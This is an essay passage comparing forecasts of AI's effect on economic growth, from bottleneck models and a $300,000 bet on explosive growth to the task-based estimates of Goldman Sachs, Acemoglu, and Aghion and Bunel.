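A bottleneck is a task that stays scarce and limits output however cheap everything else becomes. Suppose that half of all tasks are mental and half are physical, and that output is the harmonic mean of the two:

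output = 2 ÷ (1/mental + 1/physical)

Both halves start at 1, so output is 1. If AI then makes mental work free and unlimited, the first fraction falls to zero and output rises only to 2. Spread over ten years, that doubling adds about 7 percent a year, and then the boost ends. ARK expects about that growth rate from much less automation.

The calculation assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they and their equipment all moved into physical work, that half would double too and total output would be four times as high. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for such moves in their version.

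The result also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. A lower elasticity means a tighter bottleneck. The harmonic mean has an elasticity of 0.5, GATE's default is about 0.6, and Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The table shows output, which starts at 1, after half of all tasks become free.

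| Elasticity of substitution | Displaced workers stay idle | All of them move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 (harmonic mean) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| About 0.6 (GATE) | 2.9 | 5.8 |

Even the largest of these gains would amount to only 19 percent growth a year if spread over ten years, but 42 percent a year over five. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as its extent. The share of tasks that AI can't do also matters. With an elasticity of 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu find that automating 90 percent of tasks would raise output a hundredfold. Growth would average less than 30 percent a year only if that increase took more than 17 years.

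### Jones and Tonetti's slower explosion

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti put the bottleneck objection into a full model of growth. They first looked at the past and found that most of the benefit of automation comes from handing more tasks to machines, because machines get better at their tasks much faster than people do. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of their later TFP growth would not have happened.

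Jones and Tonetti then simulated two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern, US growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed steady. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, more than double the historical rate, and reaches about 6 percent in 2030 and nearly 10 percent in 2040. Even in this second scenario, growth in 2030 is slower than ARK forecasts for the world.

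The fast scenario ends in explosive growth, with income becoming infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Davidson also accepts that a single essential task that AI can't do could prevent explosive growth. The two sides agree on what full automation would do, but disagree about when, or whether, the last bottlenecks will disappear. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that people will still have to decide which problems computers should work on, so the large gains will come late. Benjamin Jones has argued that bottlenecks could also slow research.

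Some of the numbers behind the slow scenario are sensitive to uncertain estimates. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks businesses had automated each year, a step they call "heroic." From its answers, they calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

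Their estimate for mental work also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. They find that unlimited automation of this work, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth. If all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, output would rise by nearly 80 percent. Many office workers would be less productive in jobs such as electrical work, so the likely gain is somewhere in between.

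*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to an earlier draft, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) also objects to the timing. The blogger expects automation sooner and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Charles Jones's fastest scenario.

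### Forecasts after debate and a $300,000 bet

Davidson suggests that economists may give explosive growth low odds simply because nobody has shown them the case for it. He was discussing a survey in which every expert was at least 90 percent sure that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year through 2100. The survey showed them growth rates for the twentieth century but not the longer-run acceleration in growth, and it didn't mention advanced AI.

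The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is some evidence against this explanation. AI experts debated the future with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Even after the debate, the superforecasters put the chance of 15 percent growth by 2100 at 2.5 percent, while the AI experts put it at 25 percent. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?*, an August 2026 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, discusses the result.

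That same month, three people bet on a much earlier date, and two bet against them. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the three win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. One of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll. The other two, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, staked $25,000 each, and Andrew Ho staked $100,000 against each of them, which brings the total to $300,000.

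During the negotiations, the bettors added two clauses. GDP per person must be 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics come to count AI systems as people. If the government's first estimate is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the bettors will wait for the third. They will also adjust the payments for inflation.

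At odds of 4 to 1, someone who stakes $1 on fast growth either wins $4 or loses $1, so the bet breaks even if the chance of winning is 20 percent. MacAskill's side should therefore think the chance is higher than that, and Moll's side should think it is lower. MacAskill's side may need to be somewhat more confident than 20 percent, because it would collect its winnings in a much richer country, where an extra dollar is probably worth less. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll.

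The threshold is half of Davidson's 30 percent but more than three times the strong annual rate of US GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026. Moll would still win if US growth per person matched the 7 percent that Winton forecasts for the world.

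## Why Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu expect much smaller gains

Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu list the tasks that people do at work, estimate how many AI could take over or speed up, and calculate how much that would save. They do not extrapolate past growth or model a loop in which AI builds more AI. Their method can only produce a level effect, because the gains stop once AI has reached every task on the list.

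### Goldman's count of tasks

Hatzius and colleagues started with a database of the tasks in more than 900 US occupations. It sorts work into 39 activities, and they judged that generative AI could do 13 of them, such as processing information and scheduling. The database also rates difficulty from 1 to 7. They assumed that AI could handle anything up to level 4, such as completing tax forms for a small business, but not level 6, such as ruling on a complicated motion in court.

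Goldman Sachs estimated each occupation's task exposure, the share of its work that AI could in principle do or speed up. The estimates were 46 percent for office and administrative support, 44 percent for legal work and 6 percent for construction. The average was about 25 percent for the United States and 18 percent for the world.

Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman then assumed that AI would replace workers if it could do at least half of their job, and assist them if it could do 10 to 49 percent. Under these assumptions, AI would replace 7 percent of US workers, assist 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected. Goldman also assumed that most replaced workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive.

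Most of the gain comes from the assisted workers. Studies of companies that adopted AI early generally found that output per worker grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster afterwards. If 63 percent of workers gained 2 points a year, economy-wide labor productivity would grow about 1.3 points faster. Goldman's estimate is 1.2 points if AI displaces nobody and 1.5 in the baseline.

Those studies are weak evidence. They appeared between 2019 and 2022, so they measured older kinds of AI, and the companies that adopt a technology first often have the most to gain. Goldman also relies on the productivity booms that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. Each began about 20 years after the invention, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted it, and raised annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for a decade. Goldman therefore spreads its projected gain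 over ten years, starting when about half of businesses have adopted AI. If the same gain took 20 years, the annual boost would be half as large.

The result depends heavily on what AI can do. If AI could do only level 2 tasks, such as tracking prices in a small shop, the boost would fall to 0.3 points a year. At level 6 it would rise to 2.9. Since 2023, AI models have moved well past level 4 in many kinds of office work, so on ability alone the higher figure now looks more realistic than the baseline.

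The estimate mostly leaves out robots. Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI could not automate jobs that are largely physical or outdoor, which excludes much of what ARK expects from robotaxis and household robots. In a separate scenario that combines AI with robotics, exposure rises from 25 to 35 percent. If the productivity gain rose in proportion, it would be about 2 percentage points a year, roughly half the extra growth ARK forecasts.

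### Goldman's forecast three years later

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman's Joseph Briggs still expects AI to eventually raise productivity by 15 percent in the United States and other developed economies. But Briggs now thinks the transition could displace up to 9 percent of workers, compared with 6 to 7 percent in a 2025 estimate that assumed the same productivity gain. Many of the job losses may not come until a recession, because that is when companies have tended to automate routine work.

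By Goldman's rule, the ten-year boom has not begun. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day*, reports that Goldman's March 2026 adoption tracker showed fewer than 19 percent of US establishments using AI. Adoption is higher among larger companies. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts government survey data through October, when 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the survey question used to cover only AI used in producing goods or services and now covers any business function.

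Goldman Sachs expects AI to start measurably affecting US GDP in 2027, but the full gains would take longer. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman found a lag of 8 to 12 years in the computer era while businesses reorganized. A similar lag after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would delay the full gains until 2030 to 2034, too late to contribute much to ARK's forecast for this decade.

Goldman Sachs has so far found no meaningful effect from AI across the economy. Companies that measured AI's effect on specific tasks did report a median productivity gain of about 30 percent, mainly in customer support and software development, according to Goldman research that Fortune (2026) reported in March. But only 10 percent of S&P 500 management teams had quantified such effects, and companies with good results have more reason to publish them.

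Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

The boost from building AI may soon fade. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that Jan Hatzius expects it to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. AI investment is still rising rapidly, but Hatzius expects it to rise more slowly as a share of GDP over the next year. He still thinks the investment will raise productivity. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, is less sure and sees no sign of AI in TFP growth yet.

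If investment slows before productivity picks up, growth could dip in the meantime. That would be a problem for Winton's forecast, which attributes almost half of the acceleration to investment.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu also starts from tasks but needs only four numbers:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × saving in labor costs × labor's share of costs

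The formula is based on Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics that holds for small changes. If an activity makes up 5 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 5 percent of 10 percent, or 0.5 percent.

Acemoglu takes the numbers from earlier research. One study found that AI could substantially speed up tasks worth 19.9 percent of GDP. Another found that companies could profitably automate 23 percent of the tasks that computer vision (software that interprets images) could do. Acemoglu applies this percentage to AI in general over the next ten years, so he estimates that AI will change 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of the economy.

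Acemoglu estimates the savings by averaging two experiments. An AI assistant made customer-service workers 14 percent more productive, and ChatGPT made professionals 40 percent more productive at writing tasks. The average saving of 27 percent applies only to labor, which accounts for 53.5 percent of costs in the exposed tasks, so total costs fall by about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent more TFP after ten years.

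The earlier figure of 0.71 percent came from a draft that put labor's share at 57 percent. Changing only that share gives the earlier figure, since 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 is 0.0071.

Acemoglu's lower estimate, 0.53 percent, allows for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. These tasks depend on context and have no obvious measure of success, so AI has less to learn from than in customer support, where it is fairly clear whether an answer solved the problem. If a quarter of the affected tasks were hard in this way and AI saved only a quarter as much on them, the total gain would fall by about a fifth, roughly the size of Acemoglu's reduction. Extra investment would add to the gain, so a 0.66 percent increase in TFP becomes an increase of about 1 percent in GDP.

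The forecast is small mainly because so little of the economy changes. Even if AI did the human part of the affected tasks at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only 0.046 × 0.535, or about 2.5 percent over ten years. The gain could be much larger only if AI affected many more tasks.

### The same formula with different numbers

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) use Acemoglu's formula with estimates based on their own reading of the research. The MIT Stone Center lists their numbers beside Acemoglu's.

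| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | About 10 |

No single input explains the tenfold difference. Three moderately higher numbers multiply into a much higher one.

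Aghion and Bunel's best argument is that Acemoglu underestimates the share of tasks worth automating. His 23 percent figure reflects the cost of computer vision at the time of the study, so using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by 22 percent a year. If that continued, the share would reach about 50 percent within ten years, and if costs halved every year it would reach 80 percent. Changing only this input to 50 percent would raise Acemoglu's estimate from 0.66 to about 1.4 percent.

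Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure is less convincing, although it affects their result the most. It comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require rather than of individual tasks, and it does not measure a share of GDP. They acknowledge this and assume that the GDP share would be similar. With Acemoglu's exposure figure of 20 percent and their other three inputs, the gain would be 0.23 percentage points a year, about a third of their result.

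They describe 0.68 points a year as a median estimate, within a range from 0.07 to 1.24. The low end comes from multiplying together the lowest values found in the research for each uncertain input, and the high end from multiplying the highest. Acemoglu's forecast is at the very bottom of this range.

Other methods also give higher estimates. Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the digital technology wave in the United States, and 1.3 points if it matched electrification in Europe. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project gains separately for 65 US industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade.

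These estimates are much closer to Goldman's than they appear. If labor receives 60 percent of income and capital keeps pace with output, a 6.8 percent gain in TFP raises output per hour by about 11 percent, compared with the 15 percent Goldman expects. Aghion and Bunel use Acemoglu's method, but their result is closer to Goldman's forecast than to his.

### What the formula leaves out

Even with different inputs, the formula measures only savings on work that people already do, while much of the growth from past technologies came from new products and new kinds of work. Hatzius and colleagues cite research showing that 60 percent of today's workers work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Goldman's economists largely accept Acemoglu's point that many exposed tasks are not yet worth automating, but they object that he gives too little weight to workers moving into other jobs and to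 the creation of new tasks.

The formula also omits research. If AI helps scientists find ideas faster, it could raise the growth rate permanently, as in Davidson's loop. Aghion and Bunel leave this out too and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. They also say the effect might be slow to arrive because, for example, an AI system can suggest millions of new materials, but someone still has to make and test them. They add that a few large companies control much of the data and computing power AI requires, and could hold back growth by keeping new competitors out.

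Acemoglu's evidence on savings also comes from two experiments done in 2023 or earlier, and today's models are far more capable. The improvement matters mainly because newer models can do tasks that the exposure study left out, including some that Acemoglu considered hard to learn. Larger savings on the same 4.6 percent of the economy would not change his result much.

But ability does not automatically become output. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity at their own firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three, or a little under half a percentage point a year. That is several times Acemoglu's rate and about a third of Goldman's.

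In June 2026 Acemoglu argued that very large gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most human work. He could therefore agree with Davidson, whose case for explosive growth assumes such AI. The formula would be little help if such AI existed, since it holds only for small changes.

### Whether the dispute is about AI or the economy

The forecasts may differ because economists underestimate AI. The survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) tests this by asking people what they expect AI to do and then what would happen to the economy if AI advanced rapidly. The respondents are academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with very accurate track records and members of the general public.

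The median respondent in each group, including AI company employees, expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 and US GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year. That is less than one percentage point above what government agencies and private forecasters typically expect, which is 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

The survey also described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. In this scenario, robots can get around any home and work faster than a person, and they do all the work in automated factories. Economists gave it an average probability of 14 percent. If it came true, experts expected annual growth of around 4 percent, while the median economist expected 3.5 percent. Growth of 3.5 percent would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than it would be with 2.5 percent growth, according to *Forecasting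 the Economic Effects of AI*.

An economist who became certain of rapid progress would therefore add about one point to the growth forecast. The result would still be far below Winton's 7 percent forecast for the world, and much further below the explosive-growth forecasters' 30 percent, even though the rapid-progress scenario includes capable household robots several years before Winton expects them to matter. Most of the gap between these economists and the explosive-growth forecasters must come from different views of the economy, such as how tight the bottlenecks are and how quickly businesses can change.

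The 14 percent may already be out of date, because AI has advanced quickly since the survey appeared in March 2026. The 3.5 percent should hold up better, because respondents assumed the progress instead of predicting it. However, they had to imagine an economy unlike any that has existed, and their estimates may be too close to familiar growth rates.

A model by other economists produces much faster growth from similar technology. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth climbs to 15 percent a year, but almost a fifth of cognitive workers have no job and labor's share of income drops by a quarter, to 45 percent. The 2.1 points a year of TFP growth for this scenario is a six-year average, so it doesn't show how fast the economy is growing by the end.

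Charles Jones co-wrote that paper and, with Tonetti, the scenario in which bottlenecks keep US growth slow for decades. The two results assume different speeds for the spread of automation, so an economist can take bottlenecks seriously and still consider 15 percent growth possible. Views about AI affect the results of Jones's models much more than they affect the survey answers.

### Three tests

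In a May 2026 article, Anton Shenk proposed three tests of AI's economic effect: wages by occupation, the depth of adoption and the productivity of research.

Wages can help show whether AI is assisting workers or replacing them. Pay in exposed occupations should hold up or rise if AI mostly assists workers, but if AI replaces them, it should fall behind while people who do the remaining bottleneck tasks earn more. The early evidence is more about jobs than pay. Fortune reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is shrinking by more than 4 percent a year. Carollo and colleagues find small and mixed effects on the labor market as a whole.

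Depth of adoption means how much work people do with AI, not how many companies have tried it. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of firms use AI, but that executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. This light use could explain why large gains on single tasks have not shown up in company results. If heavy users also showed no gains, that would be much stronger evidence for Acemoglu's view.

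Research productivity is the most important test for explosive growth, because Davidson's loop needs AI to produce ideas faster than they become harder to find. The number of useful discoveries that survive testing per dollar of research spending, including computing costs, is a better measure of it than the number of hypotheses or candidate materials AI generates.
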